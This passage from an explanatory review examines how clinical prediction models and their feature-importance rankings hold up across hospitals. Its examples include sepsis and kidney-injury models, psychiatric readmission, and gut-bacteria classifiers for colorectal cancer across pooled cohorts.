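The new version still uses records of care, including the drugs and procedures a patient has received and the nurses' assessments, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026). The timing of care also matters, because Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available yet, and hospitals differ in how quickly they produce one. For this reason, Wong and colleagues had to exclude 9.8% of sepsis cases at one health system and 30.1% at another.

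### Predicting the loss before the move

Testing a model at a new hospital requires that hospital's records and outcomes. Song and colleagues wanted to estimate the loss of AUROC with much less data, so they developed a statistic that measures how different the two sites' patients look to the model. They call it the adjusted maximum mean discrepancy. For each feature, it combines three averages:

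average similarity within the source + average similarity within the target − 2 × average similarity between source and target

The similarity of two values is 1 if they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Suppose 30% of source patients and 10% of target patients have a yes/no feature, and a "yes" and a "no" have a similarity of 0.61. The average similarity is 0.835 between two source patients, 0.929 between two target patients, and 0.866 between a source patient and a target patient. The distance is the sum of the first two averages minus twice the third, or about 0.03. It would be 0 if both sites had the same percentage.

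The method gives more weight to features with a higher gain in the source model. If the target data lack a feature, the method fills its column with extreme values that are rare in the source data, which makes the distance large. The total distance therefore jumped when the researchers included the vancomycin code, and fell again as they added features that all the sites recorded.

With the 13 most important features, the correlation between this distance and the loss of AUROC at the five sites was 0.95. A new hospital would need to provide only those 13 columns. The fitted line was

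loss of AUROC = −0.018 + 0.344 × distance

Song and colleagues illustrate the equation with a distance of 0.1, for which they expect the AUROC to fall from 0.81 to 0.77. But they leave out the −0.018 term. Including it gives a loss of 0.016 and an AUROC of 0.79.

The correlation of 0.95 comes from only five sites, so its standard 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to almost 1. The true uncertainty is greater, because the researchers tried different numbers of features and chose 13 because it gave the highest correlation at the same five sites. They repeated the analysis with each site as the source and with three kinds of model, and 16 of the 18 correlations were above 0.9. The average slope across all of these was 0.257, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.44. For a distance of 0.4, that means a loss anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.16, which could be negligible or very serious.

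The distance also compares one feature at a time and doesn't use outcomes. If two hospitals had the same distribution of haemoglobin values but haemoglobin had opposite effects on risk, the distance for haemoglobin would be zero.

El-Hay and Yanover (2022), in *Estimating Model Performance on External Samples from Their Limited Statistical Characteristics*, propose a method that needs only summary statistics from the target, such as published averages of patient characteristics. As they explain in a forum post, *Call for collaborators*, they reweight the source patients until their statistics match the target's, then measure the model's performance on the weighted patients. This would not solve the vancomycin problem, because it would give more weight to Kansas patients who really had not received the drug, while the target hospital's patients would include many who had received it under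 another code.

### Did different risk factors cause the loss?

Song and colleagues write in their abstract that their work "reveals heterogeneity of risk factors across populations to be the cause" of the lower scores. Their evidence is that the refitted models ranked features differently and that the distance statistic tracked the losses. Either result could come from differences between patients or between record systems. The clearest case, vancomycin, is a difference in coding. They are more cautious in their discussion, where they also name vocabulary and documentation as likely causes.

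The rankings are also weak evidence, because the study does not measure how much rankings from two halves of the Kansas data would differ, and because the sites ranged in size from 19,542 stays to 153,821.

A direct test would be to convert all the vancomycin codes to a single "received vancomycin" column, retrain the Kansas model and apply it to the other sites again. Any recovery in AUROC would be due to the coding. After the same was done for the other drugs and tests, the remaining loss would better reflect real differences in patients and care. Song and colleagues trained models on only the variables that all the sites shared, but they did so to check the distance statistic, not to divide the loss among its causes.

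### The same eight features at four hospitals

A later study avoids several of these problems by using the same small set of eight features, including age, diagnoses and length of stay, at every hospital. In *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders*, Ren, Yoon and colleagues (2025) predicted whether psychiatric patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The four hospitals are in the Boston area, belong to one health system and share a database. The researchers trained the models on equal numbers of rows and kept each patient in either the training or the test data at every site.

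Random forests and logistic regressions had an average F1 score of 0.616 at other hospitals, compared with 0.661 at the hospitals where they were trained. Length of stay had the highest permutation importance at all four hospitals, but that importance varied by a factor of about 20. The table also includes the accuracy of predicting that no patient is readmitted, which follows from each hospital's readmission rate.

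| Hospital | Accuracy if nobody returns | Forest's accuracy | Importance of length of stay | Change in odds of return per extra day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General | 56.7% | 76.5% | 0.175 | −1.9% |
| McLean | 71.7% | 74.5% | 0.029 | none |
| Brigham and Women's | 67.1% | 65.6% | 0.008 | +1.3% |
| Faulkner | 78.9% | 81.4% | 0.009 | +1.0% |

The last column comes from the logistic regressions. A longer stay went with fewer readmissions at Massachusetts General and with more at both Brigham and Women's and Faulkner. The low importance at Brigham and Women's is little evidence that length of stay doesn't matter there, because the forest was less accurate than always predicting that nobody returns.

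Ren and colleagues then reweighted the training patients to resemble those of the target hospital. This barely changed the scores, so differences in the mix of the eight features explain little of the loss. Perhaps the hospitals differ in something the records leave out, such as how ill the patients are. McLean treats only psychiatric patients, while the others are general hospitals.

A forest trained at McLean ranked Massachusetts General's patients almost as well as that hospital's own forest (AUROC 0.736), which goes against the idea that every hospital has its own pattern. McLean's forest must have learned much of what predicts readmission at Massachusetts General, even though length of stay had a low importance at McLean. Computing the importance of length of stay for the McLean forest on Massachusetts General's patients would show whether the gap in importance comes from the patients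 or from the model.

### Other clinical models in new hospitals

Clinical models usually perform worse at new hospitals, but the size of the drop varies widely. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025), a meta-analysis of intensive care models, found that AUROC fell by 0.037 on average, with individual results ranging from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. For kidney injury, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury* (2025) reports typical losses of 0.05 to 0.1 and lists coding standards and clinical routines among the possible causes.

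*Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 more recent studies. AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 on the data used to develop the models and from 0.58 to 0.87 on other data. A random forest with only 20 variables had an AUROC of 0.85 at the hospital where it was developed and 0.74 to 0.81 at five other Chinese hospitals, and it improved when refitted locally.

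Bakhit and colleagues conclude that a short list of features and local recalibration help a model transfer more than a complex algorithm does. A short list does leave fewer features that another hospital might not record. But Hourani, Jakubowska and Małyszko (2026), in *Forecasting ICU Acute Kidney Injury with Actionable Lead Time*, used 61 features in an XGBoost model that scored 0.88 in development, 0.84 on later patients and 0.82 at other hospitals. Its score fell less than the 20-variable forest's did at its worst site. The studies used different patients and definitions, so comparing them can't settle whether a short list helps a model transfer.

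The choice of algorithm may matter less than the choice of features. *An interpretable XGBoost model for contrast-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) describes an eight-feature model that worked at a second hospital without refitting. Logistic regression with the same eight features did nearly as well.

High accuracy on a second data set can also be misleading. Mumu, Hossain and Anzum (2026), in *An explainable machine learning framework for cross-dataset chronic kidney disease risk prediction*, adapted a tree-based model to a new data set and reached 91.97% accuracy. But 1,524 of the 1,659 people in that data set had the disease, so predicting disease for everyone would have been 91.9% accurate. The model recognised only 5.74% of the people without the disease, or about seven of 122. An importance ranking for such a model reveals almost nothing about what distinguishes sick people from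 healthy ones. Mumu and colleagues call their work exploratory.

Local training doesn't make a model behave the same way everywhere either. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues had tuned the sepsis model to their own past patients before using it. To detect 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alert threshold at 14 out of 100, while the other three needed thresholds of 29 to 37. Michigan would have missed more cases if it had used Emory Healthcare's threshold of 37, and Emory's staff would have faced many more false alarms with a threshold of 14.

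## Gut bacteria and colorectal cancer across many cohorts

Some feature rankings do hold up in new hospitals and countries. One of the best tested comes from the stool bacteria of people with colorectal cancer (cancer of the colon or rectum). In *Metagenomic analysis of colorectal cancer datasets identifies cross-cohort microbial diagnostic signatures* (2019), Thomas, Manghi and colleagues trained random forests to tell these patients from people whose colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel, had found no tumour. They combined five published cohorts (groups of people studied together) with two new Italian ones, and kept two more for a final test. Some cohorts included people with adenomas, benign growths that can turn into cancer over several years.

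| Cohort | Cancer | Adenoma | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 53 | 42 | 61 |
| China | 74 | 0 | 54 |
| Austria | 46 | 47 | 61 |
| US | 52 | 0 | 52 |
| US and Canada | 27 | 27 | 28 |
| Italy (Vercelli) | 29 | 27 | 24 |
| Italy (Milan) | 32 | 0 | 28 |
| Germany (final test) | 60 | 0 | 65 |
| Japan (final test) | 40 | 0 | 40 |

Each row of the data is one person's stool sample, each column is a bacterial species, and each value is that species' share of the microbes in the sample. The forests had 1,000 trees, with at least five people in every leaf.

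### Prediction within and between cohorts

Thomas and colleagues first trained and tested forests inside each cohort, using ten-fold cross-validation repeated 20 times. The AUC ranged from 0.58 to 0.92. The study's averages leave out the US and Canadian cohort, which had far less sequence data than the others. The other six cohorts had an average AUC of 0.81. These scores are noisy. The Vercelli cohort, for example, has only 53 people with cancer or no tumour, so each test fold held about five, and repeating the cross-validation doesn't add more people.

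Most forests did worse when applied to a different cohort, with AUCs from 0.50 to 0.86. Thomas and colleagues suggest that differences in laboratory methods and populations may explain the drop.

Leave-one-dataset-out validation gave much better results. Forests trained on six cohorts and tested on the seventh scored 0.84 on average, and at least 0.80 on each of the six cohorts with enough sequence data. A forest trained on all seven scored 0.90 (Germany) and 0.81 (Japan) on the two cohorts kept for the final test.

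Pooling cohorts gives a forest more people to train on and a more varied sample, and either could explain the gain. When the French cohort is left out, 507 people remain for training, compared with 53 to 128 in any single cohort. Training on two cohorts instead of one raised the median AUC by 10% to 13%, and further cohorts helped less, but each added cohort increased both the number of people and their variety. Comparing a forest trained on 100 people from one cohort with one trained on 100 people from six would separate the two effects.

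Piccinno, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Pooled analysis of 3,741 stool metagenomes from 18 cohorts*, repeated the design on a much larger collection that includes many of the earlier samples.

| Average AUC, cancer against controls | Thomas and colleagues | Piccinno and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested within a cohort | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Trained on one cohort, tested on another | 0.50 to 0.86 (range) | 0.72 |
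| Tested on the cohort left out | 0.84 | 0.85 |

Piccinno and colleagues give the earlier average for left-out cohorts as 0.81, probably because they count the cohort with little sequence data. The benefit of the extra samples is therefore between 0.01 and 0.04. Scores for individual left-out cohorts still ranged from 0.71 to 0.97.

### The species that stayed near the top

Thomas and colleagues ranked the species by the forest's built-in score, which in scikit-learn is split importance. *Peptostreptococcus stomatis* had the highest average rank. *Fusobacterium nucleatum*, *Parvimonas micra*, *Porphyromonas asaccharolytica*, *Gemella morbillorum* and *Clostridium symbiosum* were also near the top.

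The researchers also used a method without trees, comparing each species' average abundance in patients and controls within each cohort and combining the differences. The forests' seven highest-ranked species were among those with the largest differences. This agreement makes it unlikely that the forests' ranking was an artifact of the trees, but both methods used the same samples, so a flaw in the data could have affected both.

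The bias of split importance toward columns with many distinct values is also an unlikely explanation. A species absent from most samples has mostly zeros in its column, and so fewer distinct values. Several of the top species normally live in the mouth and are rare in healthy guts, so the bias should have lowered their scores.

Thomas and colleagues retrained the forests on only the top-ranked species to see how few were needed, redoing the ranking each time without the test data. Sixteen species were enough for an AUC above 0.8 in most cohorts, and adding all the others improved the average by only about 2%.

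Agreement was weaker beyond the leading species. For the two Italian cohorts, the lists of species that differed between patients and controls only partly overlapped, although the same facility had sequenced both. A 2019 analysis found that cancer patients had significantly more species in their stool than controls, but Piccinno and colleagues found no significant difference in their larger collection.

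Piccinno and colleagues also compared each species' average rank in the forests with its difference in abundance between patients and controls. The Spearman correlation was 0.41, which they take as support for both methods. The correlation is only moderate, but the two scores measure different things. The difference in abundance is calculated for each species separately, while a forest divides importance among species that carry the same information.

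Importance rankings also depend on how the columns are defined. The software used in 2025 separates *F. nucleatum* into five types, all of which were more abundant in cancer patients. If a forest divides the importance of one species among five columns, *F. nucleatum* can fall in the ranking even though it is just as useful for prediction.

Piccinno and colleagues avoided this problem for mouth bacteria by testing them as a group. With only the species typical of the mouth, the average AUC on left-out cohorts was 0.83, almost as high as the 0.85 for all species. Without the mouth species, it was 0.79. The mouth bacteria carry most of the useful information, but the other species can replace much of it.

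### The 2026 reanalysis of 27 studies

In 2026 researchers from the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), Leiden University Medical Center and other institutes published a reanalysis in *Cell Host & Microbe* of 6,779 stool profiles from 27 studies. The profiles were already public, so they probably include many from the earlier cohorts. EMBL's *Large-scale microbiome study identifies robust colorectal cancer signature* describes the classifier only as a machine learning algorithm that scores how "cancer-like" a person's gut bacteria are, without naming the algorithm, so the study is evidence about the bacteria and not about tree ensembles.

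The original studies used two kinds of sequencing. Shotgun sequencing reads fragments of all the DNA in a sample. Amplicon sequencing reads part of a single gene that all bacteria have. It is cheaper but often can't distinguish closely related bacteria. To combine the two, the researchers described the bacteria in every sample by genus, according to the published data set, *Harmonized fecal microbiome profiles from Pekel and Karcher et al., 2026* (2026).

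The pattern of bacteria associated with cancer was consistent across populations, both kinds of sequencing, and patients who developed cancer early or late in life. *Meta-analysis reveals universal microbiome signatures for colorectal cancer*, from Leiden's centre for infectious diseases, reports that patients tend to share the same genera but that subspecies of *Fusobacterium* vary by region. The subspecies *animalis* was more common in cancer patients on every continent studied, while several other types appeared almost only in patients from Asia. A feature for the whole genus could therefore rank high everywhere, while a feature for one of those types might matter only in Asian cohorts.

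The researchers also examined 906 samples of intestinal tissue. The bacteria more common in tumours resembled those in the stool pattern. Tissue and stool are collected and processed differently, so an artefact of stool processing would be unlikely to appear in both. The bacteria were already detectable in tissue from early-stage tumours. Detection from stool was somewhat less accurate for early tumours and for those further from the rectum, possibly because fewer of their bacteria reach the sample.

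EMBL gives no AUC in its account, but says the classifiers did not perform as well as the faecal immunochemical test, a common screening test that detects blood in stool. Thomas and colleagues' forest had done slightly better than a stool blood test, but the comparison covered only 110 people from the French cohort. In *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, Modi (2026) concludes from studies of several cohorts that bacteria can add information to other tests but should not be used alone.

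### Weak signals from adenomas

Screening prevents cancer mainly by finding growths, called adenomas, that doctors can remove before they become malignant. The bacterial models are poor at this. Thomas and colleagues' forests had AUCs between 0.46 and 0.58 for telling people with adenomas from healthy controls, and pooling cohorts gave an average of 0.54. No single species differed significantly between the two groups. A feature ranking from such a model would mostly reflect noise.

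Even with 702 adenoma samples, Piccinno and colleagues found no significant overall difference from controls. In the 2026 reanalysis, the changes in people with adenomas were weaker than those in cancer patients, and the two sets of changes overlapped little. The results of classifiers trained specifically on adenomas varied between cohorts.

Piccinno and colleagues suggest that gut bacteria may matter more in the change from adenoma to cancer than in earlier phases. But the same result would appear if the bacteria played no part in that change and simply grew well around an established tumour.

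### What made the agreement possible

All three projects processed the raw sequences from every cohort in the same way, so each column meant the same thing across cohorts. In the kidney injury study, by contrast, most variables were missing at one or more sites.

Stool also contains plenty of bacterial DNA, whereas the retracted tumour study had to find traces of microbes among human DNA and mistook human reads for bacteria. Thomas and colleagues considered shotgun sequencing of bacteria on the bowel lining infeasible at the time because the samples contain too much human DNA.

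The variety of the cohorts also helped. Modi lists collection devices, DNA extraction chemicals, sequencing machines and software as sources of batch effects. Within one cohort, such an effect can coincide with the diagnosis. In some of the five colorectal cancer studies used to test *Melody*, a method for combining microbiome studies, sequencing depth differed significantly between patients and controls. Deeper sequencing detects more rare species, so a forest could learn to recognise sequencing depth. Laboratories that work differently are unlikely to share the same bias, so a split that exploits one cohort's bias gains little in the pooled data.

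The leading species also have a plausible link to the disease. In animal experiments, *F. nucleatum* helped tumours develop and progress. Many of the mouth species that were more common in patients live in dental plaque, and such bacteria may also form films on the bowel wall. Plausibility alone would be weak evidence, since some top features in the retracted study were also plausible, but here it supports a pattern that had already appeared in separate groups of patients.

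Thomas and colleagues also tested whether their forest was detecting an unhealthy gut in general rather than cancer. They added 60 people with another disease to the controls of each final-test cohort, then repeated the test with 60 healthy people from the same outside study instead. Comparing the two results separates the effect of the disease from the effect of adding another study's samples. The AUC was 3% to 4% lower with ulcerative colitis patients than with healthy people, and 5% to 9% lower with Crohn's disease patients. The forest therefore confuses these inflammatory bowel diseases with cancer to some extent.

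### Confounders that many cohorts may share

Adding cohorts cannot remove a confounder that affects all of them in the same way. Before a colonoscopy, people take laxatives that flush out the bowel and disturb its bacteria. In the German cohort, the cancer patients gave their samples after colonoscopy, and the study does not report when the controls gave theirs. If the controls had not recently taken laxatives, some of the AUC of 0.90 could come from the laxatives rather than the cancer.

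Medication is another possible confounder. The two Italian cohorts in the 2019 study excluded anyone who had taken antibiotics in the previous six months, while a Turkish cohort in the 2025 study excluded only those who had taken them in the previous month. The Turkish cohort's patients came from a hospital and its controls from a university department, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

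Thomas and colleagues adjusted their comparisons of individual species for age, sex and body mass index, which made little difference. The 2026 data set lists the same three characteristics for each person, along with country and cancer stage, but not diet, medication or bowel preparation. Carvalho, Gschwendtner and colleagues (2026), in *Stool microbiota variations along the adenoma-colorectal carcinoma sequence*, warn that failing to adjust for such factors produces false links between bacteria and disease. However, *Meta-analysis of fecal metagenomes reveals global microbial signatures* (2019), a companion to the study by Thomas and colleagues, controlled more carefully for several confounders and still found 29 species that were more common in cancer patients across eight studies.

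Diet affects the score. EMBL reports that people who ate less fibre had more cancer-like gut bacteria, and that the score fell in studies where people ate more fibre. Low fibre intake could separately raise the risk of cancer and change the bacteria, so the bacteria might predict cancer without causing it. In that case, a lower score after a change of diet would not prove that the risk had fallen.

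The tumour may also cause the change in bacteria. Piccinno and colleagues compared 95 people with stage IV cancer whose original tumour was still in the bowel with 68 whose tumour had been surgically removed. A model trained on other cohorts to recognise cancer patients separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.78. Of the 20 bacteria most strongly associated with cancer, 13 were significantly more abundant when the tumour was still there. This suggests that the tumour helps maintain the pattern, although antibiotics and bowel preparation for surgery could also have changed the bacteria.

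A cause of a disease can also be a poor predictor of it. Some strains of *Escherichia coli* produce colibactin, a toxin that damages DNA and may contribute to colorectal cancer. Piccinno and colleagues found the genes for colibactin more often in patients' samples overall, but *E. coli* strains from patients were not significantly more likely to carry them than strains from controls. They suggest that the toxin may act long before diagnosis, or may cause only a minority of cases. A random forest trained on stool samples taken at diagnosis could therefore give the toxin genes a low importance score even if the toxin had caused some of the tumours.
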